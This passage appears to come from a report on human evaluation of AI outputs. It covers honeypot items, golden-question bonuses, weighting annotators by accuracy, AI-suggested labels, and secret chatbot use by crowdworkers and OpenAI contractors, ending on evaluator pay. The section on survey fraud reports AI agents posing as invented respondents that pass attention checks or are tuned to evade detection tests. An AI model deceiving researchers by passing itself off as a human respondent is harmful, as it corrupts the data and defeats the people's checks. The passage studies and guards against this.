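Evaluators may also find a shortcut that works on every honeypot, even new ones. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, found one in Microsoft's video tests, where MTurk workers compare a processed clip with the original. They gave 26 workers with suspicious records several versions of the same honeypots. Fifteen passed the original version, one with the clips swapped and one with new file names, but failed when the researchers made the worse-looking files larger without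 changing how they looked. They had evidently been judging by file size.

The old honeypots made the results worse. One test included a level of compression that viewers shouldn't be able to see, so its average rating on a scale from −3 to 3 should have been about 0. The average was −1.60 without honeypots, −1.92 with the old ones, and −0.09 with the redesigned ones. The old honeypots probably removed people who clicked at random but kept those who looked at file sizes, which gave the second group more influence.

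The redesigned items rejected 38.8% of submissions. Naderi and Cutler also hid a second set of known-answer clips, which they used only to measure accuracy after the filtering. The accepted participants passed it 97.5% of the time. The second set is useful because the first was used to select these participants, so their scores on the first are high by design. However, neither set would detect a shortcut that worked on both.

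In text evaluation, length is the most likely shortcut. If the better answer in every honeypot is also the longer one, people who choose by length will pass and may even look like the best evaluators. Formatting and screen position can cause the same problem. A good set of honeypots includes short correct answers paired with long wrong ones, and places the correct answer on the left and right equally often. Even a good set does little to detect evaluators who use AI agents, because the agents can pass many of these checks.

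Known-answer items can sometimes reveal that a worker is using a remote desktop, which can hide the worker's location and also distorts video. Naderi and Cutler built a short test that combines answers to two video pairs, which such workers tend to get wrong, with the number of frames their connection drops. Of the people who passed, 86% were watching directly, but the test also rejected 35% of those who were. On MTurk, 68% of 1,834 supposedly US-based workers used a remote desktop at least once in six months, while the figure on Prolific was 3% of 3,180 participants.

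### When the known answer is wrong

A mistake in the answer key makes accurate evaluators more likely to fail. If the key is wrong on one item in the test with ten items and a pass mark of eight, an evaluator who is right 90% of the time has only a 10% chance of matching the key on that item, and their probability of failing the test rises from 7% to 21%. If the key is wrong on two items, the probability is about 50%.

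As with quiz questions, a team should check the answer key for any hidden test item that otherwise careful evaluators often miss. Asking evaluators to explain an answer that differs from the key would also help, though it would show them which item was the test.

Qure.ai saves a copy of the trusted answer when a honeypot enters someone's batch, and always scores against that copy. Khan's reason is that a doctor's later correction of a typo shouldn't change a score the company has already issued. That makes sense for typos, but if the doctor corrects a real mistake, the company should recalculate the scores of people it wrongly marked down.

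Some answer keys are arguable, and correcting them won't help because the question has no certain answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item with two sound accounts of the history of the bed. A careful evaluator could choose either, so the item is useless as a honeypot.

### A bonus for golden questions

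Liu and colleagues use honeypots, which they call golden questions, to decide who gets a bonus. They start from a principal-agent model, the standard way to analyse a job in which an employer (the principal) can't see how hard a worker (the agent) tries. In simplified form:

evaluator's benefit = value of the pay − cost of the effort

company's benefit = value of the data − pay

The company first sets the payment rule. The evaluator then chooses the level of effort with the greatest expected benefit to them, or turns the job down if they have a better use for their time. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues study, the company pays everyone a base amount and estimates each evaluator's effort from the golden questions. Evaluators whose estimate passes a test also receive a fixed bonus.

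A small calculation shows how the rule works. If risk doesn't matter to the evaluator, care is worthwhile when:

bonus × (chance of passing with care − chance of passing without it) > cost of taking care

Suppose evaluators get a $1 bonus for passing a test on golden questions. A careful evaluator is right 90% of the time, and a careless one guesses and is right 50% of the time. If there are two questions and both answers must be right, the careful evaluator passes 81% of the time and the careless one 25%, so being careful earns an extra 56 cents on average. If there are ten questions and at least eight answers must be right, being careful earns about 88 cents extra.

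Even with more questions, evaluators can adjust their effort to the test. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, someone whose accuracy slips from 97% to 90% still passes 99.9% of the time, so working less carefully hardly reduces their chance of a bonus. To prevent this, the company has to set the pass mark close to the standard it wants. Evaluators who meet that standard will then sometimes miss the bonus by bad luck, and those who dislike risk will want higher pay in return.

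Liu and colleagues prove that if evaluators' effort were fixed, the variance of the test's outcome would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. When evaluators adjust their effort in response to the test, the variance falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), even under the best possible rule. At that rate, going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the variance by a little more than half. The proof assumes that evaluators know the rule and calculate their best response, which few people do exactly. The general warning is still plausible, since people who learn that a test is easy have less reason to take care.

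The researchers conclude from the model that a golden question needs a nearly certain answer and must look like the other items. To find such questions, they run a reward model over the data and choose the pairs for which it is most confident about which answer people prefer. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the most confident tenth of pairs. They suggest having experts review the selection and using between a few dozen and a hundred questions.

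The two requirements conflict to some extent, because the pairs with the most certain answers are also unusually easy. A question can also be doubtful even when a model is confident of the answer. For one of the two golden questions in their experiment, evaluators had to pick the safer of two replies to a request for a way to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. One reply said there was no efficient and legal way, and the other suggested hiring licensed contractors and considering habitat protection. The first is safer, but a careful reader might see little harm in the second.

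Liu and colleagues had 90 people on Prolific each judge nine pairs of answers, two of which were tests. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both tests right. For 45 people, the tests were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to select. The researchers then compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs.

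| Type of test | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The golden questions separated good evaluators from poor ones somewhat better, as the researchers expected, but the evidence is thin. Even the larger gap is less than one of the seven pairs per person, and with groups this small, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether a bonus makes people more careful, because everyone was offered one.

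### Estimating accuracy from overlapping judgments

A team can also keep every evaluator and give more weight to those who seem more accurate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates when the true answers are unknown. Its example is medical records, in which different observers may record the same patient differently.

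A simplified version is easy to work by hand. Suppose evaluators A, B and C each choose the more accurate of two answers for several hundred items. A and B agree on 74% of the items, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Assume that each person has a fixed accuracy, p, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

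The left-hand side is 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so if A does better than chance, A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C.

These accuracies determine how much each vote counts. The odds of being right are 9 to 1 for A, 4 to 1 for B and 1.5 to 1 for C. If A chooses the left-hand answer and the others choose the right-hand one, the odds are 9 to 6 in favour of the left-hand answer, a probability of 60%. A majority vote would have picked the right-hand answer. Over many items, a majority vote would be correct 87.6% of the time and the weighted vote 90%.

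Dawid and Skene's full method also allows for evaluators who make different kinds of error, such as one who misses harmful answers and another who marks too many harmless ones as harmful. *DawidSkene*, Toloka's documentation for a software version of the method, describes two alternating steps. The first uses the votes and current error rates to estimate the probability of each possible true answer for every item. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate each evaluator's error rates. The software repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

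The method needs overlapping judgments, so it would have helped little with most of the InstructGPT data, where one contractor judged each comparison. It also fails when people share a mistake, as when three people mishear a muffled word in the same way and agree perfectly. Suppose B and C both tend to choose the longer answer, and so agree with each other 90% of the time but with A only 58% of the time. The calculation above then gives B and C an accuracy of about 95% and A about 59%, even if only A is reading for content. Khan rejected agreement as the main check at Qure.ai because of such shared mistakes.

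Honeypots can correct the estimates because they measure whether people are right, not just whether they agree. *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (2012) tested the combination using a related statistical model and many random crowds of 20 people. The more known answers the researchers gave the model, the more of the remaining questions it answered correctly. A team with only a few honeypots can therefore use them to improve its estimates of everyone's accuracy, instead of passing or failing people on weak evidence.

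### Honest minority views

As with qualification quizzes, the main objection to these checks is that they penalize evaluators for unusual views on matters of taste. Weighting evaluators by estimated accuracy has the same problem as excluding them, because it treats frequent disagreement as error.

The TikTok study shows how this could happen. Hakimi and colleagues kept six evaluators. One of them labelled 37% of the comments in the main round as hostile to immigrants, compared with 16% to 29% for the others. This person's rate was 40 percentage points higher than the others' on comments about welfare and economic competition, but within a few points of theirs on clear-cut topics. This person passed every attention check in the main round. Honeypots drawn from the welfare comments and scored against the majority's answers might have removed an attentive evaluator with a broader idea of hostility.

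Another candidate passed the attention checks but was still dropped. Their answers on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively hardly agreed with anyone else's (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.13). This could have reflected carelessness or an unusual but consistent view. Showing the candidate some of the comments again would have helped to tell which.

The usual reply to the objection is to test only clear-cut cases, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Hakimi and colleagues' data suggest choosing items on which evaluators are unanimous. An independent expert labeled 120 of their comments without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the unanimous comments but only 71.8% of the rest. Unanimous items are therefore much safer honeypots, though the expert still disagreed with 3 of the 81. Unanimity is also weaker evidence if the evaluators have similar backgrounds,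 and the researchers didn't ask about political views.

A test limited to clear cases can show that someone reads the comments and understands the question, but not how well they judge difficult cases. For matters of taste, this is probably as much as a test should do. In the tenancy evaluation, honeypots could cover the deposit rule but not rudeness. For rudeness, the company could show each evaluator some items twice and look for people who contradict themselves.

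Even that test needs a lenient pass mark. Lin and colleagues cite a dataset of emotional speech in which people who heard the same clip again gave the same answer only about 70% of the time. At that rate, 62% of people would fail a test that required them to repeat their earlier answer on at least eight of ten clips.

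## AI help for evaluators, offered and forbidden

Evaluators can get help from a language model openly, through suggestions that the organisers build into the interface, or secretly, by opening a chatbot in another window. In both cases, the organisers need to know how much of the judgment is still the evaluator's own.

### Suggested errors in translations

Evaluators of translations spend much of their time searching for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tried to shorten this search by adding a GPT-4 tool to WMT's Error Span Annotation (ESA). The tool highlighted suspected errors, then professional translators removed, changed or added marks and gave their own score. The tool tended to mark too much, because people can delete a false alarm faster than they can find a missed error.

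| | ESA | ESA with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two evaluators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between one evaluator's two scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, but the time per segment fell by only 10%. Evaluators ended up with over three times as many marks, most of them supplied by the tool, which marked 1.51 errors per segment by itself. The method therefore helps a team that wants detailed error marks much more than one that only wants scores. The two groups of evaluators may also have differed. Those without AI help marked 0.45 errors per segment, the same as the bilingual speakers in the ESA experiment described earlier, where translators working without help marked 1.00.

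The translators showed little sign of accepting the suggestions blindly. They changed as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning. The researchers also hid damaged translations among the real ones and left the damage unhighlighted. Evaluators with suggestions marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. They also became more sceptical after seeing the tool miss such obvious damage, keeping 84% of its marks in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the document just after.

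The scores are less reassuring, because evaluators with suggestions scored the damaged copy below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without. This is possibly because a translation already covered in highlights looks poor, so one more error changes the score less. The drop matters because WMT ranks systems by their scores.

The higher agreement also comes partly from the method, because two people who start from the same highlights will tend to give similar scores, whether or not the highlights are right. The highlights can also favour particular systems. Both the tool and the evaluators who used it ranked a system built on GPT-4 first, which Zouhar and colleagues see as a sign of bias towards systems that share the tool's underlying model. They suggest using two different models to produce the highlights.

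They also propose skipping segments in which the tool finds no errors. This would have saved nearly a quarter of the budget and changed the order of only one pair of systems. But if one system often made a kind of error that the tool couldn't recognise, nobody would see those errors in the skipped segments.

### Suggested labels for subjective questions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested AI suggestions on a task with no clear right answers. The 410 participants, recruited on Prolific, labelled quotes from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about health and vaccines during the pandemic. Participants chose from 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and five people labelled each quote. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note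 that it came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

The suggestions saved no time. People took 54 seconds per quote without them, 66 seconds with pre-highlighted labels and about 78 seconds with either list. Some of the extra time went to answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the suggestions themselves may not have slowed anyone down. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on simple test questions.

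The suggestions changed which labels people chose. Without suggestions, a majority of the five participants chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, and telling people that the list came from AI made little difference. The change was large enough to alter what a reader would conclude about the community. "Basing decisions on data" was a rare reason for getting vaccinated when people worked without the list (4 quotes) but a common one when they saw it (19 quotes).

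GPT-4 also appeared far more accurate when researchers scored it against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels that people chose alone, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels that people chose after seeing its list. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, gained just as much from labels that people chose after seeing its suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels, so they couldn't tell whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. A tired reader may be right to accept a suggested theme that they had overlooked. The higher score is still useless as a measure of the model, because the score would have risen whether the suggestions were good or bad.

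### Why the two results differ

The two studies differ less than they first appear to. The translators also kept most of the suggestions, and they ended up with about as many marks as the tool. Zouhar and colleagues checked for blind acceptance by counting edits and planting errors, while Schroeder and colleagues compared the labels with those of people who had seen no suggestions. By that second test, the translators' judgments shifted too, since they marked more errors and gave lower scores with suggestions.

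The two tasks still differ in three ways. A translator can check whether a highlighted word is really an error by comparing it with the source text, but someone deciding whether a quote expresses "resilience" has nothing similar to check, so a plausible suggestion is hard to reject. The translators were also professionals judging their own language, while the people labelling quotes were crowdworkers new to the themes. Finally, the translators still had to give a score after correcting the marks, whereas the labelling tool suggested the final answer itself.

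A suggestion's effect on speed probably depends on what work it replaces. A highlight replaces part of a search, but a list of themes adds text to read, because the participant still has to read the quote and consider each theme.

Suggestions therefore suit questions that evaluators can check. In the tenancy evaluation, software could highlight every deadline and sum of money in an answer for a lawyer to verify. It shouldn't suggest whether the answer is rude. For questions they can only partly check, evaluators could record their own judgment before seeing the suggestion, which would show how often it changes their minds. Leaving suggestions off a random share of items would show how much they change the overall result.

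### How common secret use is

Nobody has good figures for how often evaluators secretly ask a chatbot which of two answers is better. A click on "left" or "right" leaves no text to examine. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who write summaries or answer surveys, so it applies more to evaluators' written explanations than to their ratings.

The first estimates of AI use by crowd workers date from 2023. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystroke records and a text classifier to look for AI use among MTurk workers summarising research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific. Summarising abstracts is tedious for people and easy for models, so the rates they found were probably higher than for most crowd work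 at the time.

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of people recruited on Prolific reported having used language models to help them answer open-ended questions. The share of answers written with AI must be much lower, because the 34% includes anyone who had ever done so. Fewer than 10% used models very often, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), a Stanford business school article that shows the survey took place by November 2024. Users most often said they needed help expressing a thought, and many also blamed unclear instructions.

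In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey about drones on both platforms in summer 2025. They suspected participants of using AI if they admitted it or if their copying and pasting suggested it.

A newer worry is that software might do the whole job. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, so passing one is no longer evidence that a person did the work. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform for months, which Westwood didn't attempt. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

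Two studies from 2026 looked for such agents on real platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one, which Prolific funded and which used the company's own detection software. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the software. For the other study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) chose five detection tests that people rarely failed when they took the survey in person.

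| Source | Date | What it counts | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 2023 | Summaries written with AI | not tested | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Summaries written with AI | about 30% | not tested |
| Xu and Malkin | Summer 2025 | People suspected of using AI for written answers | 8% | 84% |
| Retraction Watch | 2026 | Responses flagged as possibly automated | under 1% (12 companies combined) | 16% |
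| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | People who failed any of five tests for AI agents | 6% | 41% |

The studies count different things, so the fall from 30% to 6% on Prolific doesn't prove that people there have stopped using AI. Someone who rewrites a chatbot's answer by hand could pass all of these tests. The difference between the platforms is more convincing, because each study that compared them found far more suspected use on MTurk.

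### What researchers have seen and done

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. The true share could be lower, since researchers who had noticed AI use were probably more willing to respond, or higher, since some use goes unnoticed. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

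The 44 researchers relied mostly on impressions. An AI-like writing style had made 28 of them suspicious, and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Only five had used detection software. Most had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions:

| Precaution | Researchers (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Warning against AI use | 21 |
| Attention checks | 19 |
| Blocked copying and pasting | 10 |
| CAPTCHA tests | 6 |

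In response to suspected use, 25 of the 44 excluded the data, 17 rejected the work, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Thirteen took no action.

### Dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

Companies that train models have another reason to worry, because if a chatbot makes the evaluators' choices, the new model learns an older model's preferences. On 22 September 2026, 404 Media reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

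Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the workforce on some projects is more than ten thousand. One contractor said that people "are let go for it all the time". Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they described as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. All the contractors are anonymous, and the report gives no count of dismissals.

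One document sets rules for contractors who review others' work. These reviewers may not use AI themselves, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. They also may not use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. Xu and Malkin, drawing on earlier research, also consider detectors unreliable, especially for short texts. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern. They may not tell evaluators what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide their AI use.

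Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models, and that it immediately removes anyone it has confirmed used one. Mercor didn't explain in its statement what counts as confirmation. A reviewer without detectors or access to the person's computer has to judge mostly by writing style and speed.

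Evaluators can also give insincere judgments without using AI. A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A ban on chatbots would not prevent this, but honeypot items might detect it.

### Which countermeasures work

Asking people clearly not to use AI takes almost no effort. On Prolific in 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated AI use at 27.6% with no precautions and 24.0% with a direct request. Combining the request with a hurdle, such as showing the text as an image, reduced the rate to about 16%. Asking people to write "in your own words" had no clear effect. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, a difference that could be due to chance.

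Asking for answers without AI also stops some AI agents from completing a survey. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in their survey, with and without such a request. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the survey included the request. Completions by Perplexity's agent fell from 21 to 7. People who want to cheat can choose an agent that ignores the request, so it deters only casual users.

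Blocking copy and paste worked badly on MTurk. Xu and Malkin suspected at least 27.5% of people of using AI with pasting blocked, compared with 84% without the block, but 29.4% of the answers were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. The block also removes evidence, because pasting is one of the best signs of AI use. Xu and Malkin therefore advise researchers to allow pasting and record it. A block would be even less effective for evaluators who only choose between answers, since they can give an AI a photograph of the screen.

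Fast work is a weak sign of AI use, although researchers and OpenAI's reviewers both look for it. In Xu and Malkin's study, the people suspected of using AI were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else, perhaps because moving text between windows takes time. Very fast work is still worth checking because it suggests carelessness, whether or not the person used AI.

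The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* attributes much apparent bot activity to people abroad who hide their location to earn money from surveys. It also describes Facebook posts selling MTurk worker numbers. Identity checks, such as checking documents and tracking accounts, make it harder to commit such fraud or run many AI agents at once, but they don't show who made the judgment after the account holder logged in.

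The cost of running agents currently gives some protection against them. A designer who knew every test Zhang and colleagues had chosen built an agent that escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. This protection is weaker for expert work, because an evaluator who earns an hour's professional pay for one comparison, as in GDPval, could easily cover that cost.

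Some researchers have gone back to in-house evaluators. A respondent to the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small group whose answers they could regularly spot-check. A manager who knows the evaluators can ask them to explain a choice or watch them do a few items, which seems the most reliable test available. However, none of these studies measured AI use among in-house evaluators, and OpenAI's contracts and reviewers did not end it. A small team also represents fewer kinds of people. One compromise is to have a few evaluators judge a sample of items under supervision, then check whether they prefer the same model as the remote group.

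Zouhar and colleagues suggest the gentler approach of offering AI help in the interface, so that evaluators have less reason to look for it elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this. Its advantage is that everyone gets the same help and the team knows what that help was.

### What false accusations cost

Any test will sometimes flag an honest person, and the rarer cheating is, the larger the share of flagged people who are honest. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 2.4% of the 211 people who took the survey in person failed at least one of the five tests. If the tests catch every AI agent and flag honest people at the same rate online, nearly 40% of those who failed on Prolific would be innocent, since only 6% failed there. On MTurk, where 41% failed, the figure would be under 4%, so a failure could justify an accusation on MTurk but would not be enough on Prolific.

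These figures are rough, because 2.4% of 211 is only five people. But a check with that error rate, run once on 10,000 honest contractors, would flag about 240 of them.

Cruder signs of AI use are less reliable. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some were probably using AI, but others may have been looking up a word or moving their own text. Judging by style is also risky. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study read the answers and rated how likely each was to come from AI. Of the people they suspected, one in five showed none of the other signs, and nobody knows whether those people had used AI.

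A worker accused of using AI can lose pay and be removed from a project. People who write carefully in a second language may be especially at risk, since their prose can look too polished or too uniform. Contractors can't easily defend themselves if reviewers aren't allowed to explain the suspicion. There is a good reason for the secrecy, but a company could keep its methods private and still let the person redo a few items on a video call.

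Removing everyone suspected of using AI can also distort the results. In the Prolific survey that Zulkey describes, men, Black participants, Republicans and people with degrees were more likely than others to report using AI for writing, so removing suspects would change whose preferences a panel represents even if every suspicion were correct. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend calculating the results with and without the suspected answers. Paying for suspect work, as Xu and Malkin did, also makes a mistaken suspicion less harmful, and the expense is small compared with the harm of a wrong conclusion.

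The line between AI helping evaluators and AI doing their work for them is unclear. About half of the researchers who answered a question on acceptable use thought AI was fine in some circumstances, most often for correcting grammar. A sensible rule would let evaluators use AI to help word an explanation but require them to reach the verdict themselves. Reviewers can't tell from the finished text whether an evaluator followed this rule, so it relies mainly on trust and on evaluators understanding the reason for it.

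### What a human judgment still adds

If models judge text better than crowdworkers do, secret AI use might even improve the data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides some evidence that they can. The researchers took yes-or-no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning, and answered them for 100 texts per study. They had 13 language models do the same and 165 crowdworkers label a smaller selection.

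| Average Krippendorff's alpha | Seven clearer tasks | Seven harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Between the researchers | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between a model and the researchers (all but the oldest model) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |

The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did, even though the study blocked pasting and screened for bots. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer attentive human coders over capable models on quality alone.

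The study measured the models against three doctoral students in political science who had no practice with the instructions, so it doesn't show how models compare with a trained team. GPT-5.5 helped draft those instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. Nobody established the correct answers, so a mistake that the students and the models shared would count as agreement.

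Even if the result holds generally, crowdworkers who secretly use chatbots are a poor source of model judgments. The team pays for human work, doesn't know which model answered or what prompt it was given, and may count five answers from the same model as five independent opinions. Running a chosen model openly is cheaper, and the team can check its errors.

People are still needed to decide what the question means. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one study's vague instructions, agreement among themselves rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more closely with them. The same unclear texts had been difficult for both the researchers and the models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest using disagreement between models to find the cases that people should examine. In the tenancy evaluation, models could check thousands of answers against a lawyer's statement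 of the deposit rule, and the lawyer could review the answers on which the models disagree. A random sample of the other answers is also worth checking, because the models can all make the same mistake.

Preference questions measure people's reactions. A model may correctly predict that renters will find a blunt answer rude, but the only way to check is to ask renters, who must answer without a chatbot's help.

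## What evaluators are paid and what the law requires

An evaluator paid per item who spends ten minutes instead of five on a hard pair of answers halves their hourly earnings for that item. When evaluators are paid by the hour, the company pays for the extra time. Minimum-wage laws limit how low pay can fall, but they mostly cover employees, and the companies that supply evaluators often classify them as independent contractors.

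### Forms of payment

| Form | What it rewards | Who pays for a slow item |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Finishing items | Evaluator |
| Hourly | Recorded time | Organiser |
| Hourly with a limit per item | Finishing within the limit | Organiser up to the limit, then evaluator |
| Bonus | Passing the organiser's test | Usually evaluator |
| Retainer | Being available | Organiser |

Hourly pay with a time limit per task works much like a piece rate on long items. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, an employee of the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the worker expected pay for five. A former worker on Outlier, an annotation platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, said that on some projects, tasks expired when they ran past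 their maximum time and workers got nothing for them. This gives workers who are close to the limit a strong reason to submit whatever they have, even if it is unfinished.

The same person worked on a project that paid only if they got a model to misbehave within two hours. This payment rule rewards finding failures, but it also tempts a tester who is running out of time to report a doubtful case as a failure.

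Plain hourly pay removes the pressure to rush but can tempt evaluators to work slowly. OpenAI paid its summarization labelers by the hour in 2020, when researchers knew many of them and could see who was slow. A company with thousands of remote evaluators usually records their time with software, which leads to the disputes over monitoring described below. Bonuses tied to golden questions can reward accuracy. A retainer, a fixed fee for being on call, suits a small panel of specialists whose work arrives irregularly, such as lawyers who settle disputed items.

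There is little direct evidence that higher pay produces better judgments of text. WMT's MQM specialists earned twice as much as the ESA evaluators, but they also had different training and a different task. The union survey's best evidence concerns time limits. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet estimated times, more than half said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks for this reason at least occasionally. This could distort an evaluation even if everyone is honest, because long items will more often go to people willing to rush them.

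Better pay can't make up for bad instructions either. One fact checker in Florida guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. That guess fits the evidence that ambiguous questions make careful people disagree.

### From a piece rate to an hourly wage

An evaluator's real hourly wage depends on all the time the work takes, including time for which nobody pays:

hourly wage = (pay per item × accepted items) / (hours judging + hours training and testing + hours searching and waiting)

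Suppose the company in the tenancy example pays $1.50 for each pair of answers, and each pair took five minutes in a pilot. The pay appears to be $18 an hour. One evaluator judges 40 pairs, and the company rejects two.

| Activity | Minutes | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Judging 40 pairs | 200 | $60 |
| Reading the guidelines and taking the quiz | 35 | none |
| Looking for work and waiting | 25 | none |
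| Deduction for two rejected pairs | already counted | −$3 |
| **Total** | **260** | **$57** |

The evaluator earns $57 in 4.33 hours, or $13.15 an hour. To reach the intended $18 an hour, the company would have to pay about $2.05 per pair. It could also pay for the training and quiz directly. This is fairer to people who leave early and to candidates who fail, who would otherwise get nothing for their 35 minutes.

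The pilot behind the five-minute estimate should use people from the pool that will do the job, because staff who wrote the guidelines will work faster than recruits. A timer counts a lunch break if someone leaves the page open, and it misses reading done in another window. Evaluators also work at different speeds, so if the company bases the rate on the median time, half of them will earn less than planned. Someone who takes eight minutes per pair, with the same unpaid hour and rejections, earns $9.00 an hour.

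Two published rates show how much the comparison depends on the pay benchmark: $0.15 for a task of five audio clips, and £6 for about 40 minutes' work. The table gives the longest each job can take before hourly pay drops below a given level. Its Prolific figures are those the company published in 2025.

| Benchmark | US rate per hour | Limit for the $0.15 task | UK rate per hour | Limit for the £6 task |
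|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's minimum | $8.00 | 68 seconds | £6.00 | 60 minutes |
| Prolific's recommendation | $12.00 | 45 seconds | £9.00 | 40 minutes |
| National minimum wage, 2026 | $7.25 | 74 seconds | £12.71 (age 21 and over) | 28 minutes |
| California minimum wage, 2026 | $16.90 | 32 seconds | | |

A worker has to load, hear and judge each clip in about 15 seconds to earn even the US federal minimum wage. The £6 job pays the equivalent of £9 an hour, which matches Prolific's recommendation and HUMAINE's rate but is 29% below the UK legal minimum for employees. Study participants are not normally employees, so this comparison tests whether the pay is fair, not whether it is legal.

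US federal law allows employers to pay employees piece rates as long as total pay divided by all hours worked in the week reaches the minimum wage. Required training normally counts as work. California is stricter and requires employers to pay separately for rest breaks and other unproductive time, so a high rate per item can't make up for unpaid waiting.

### What US data workers report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives the most detailed figures on this unpaid time. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) published it with TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents named 28 vendors as employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

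The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, equivalent to $22,620 a year.

| Employment status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |

Contractors have to cover their own payroll taxes and equipment from their $20.50, so in practice they earn noticeably less than full-time employees.

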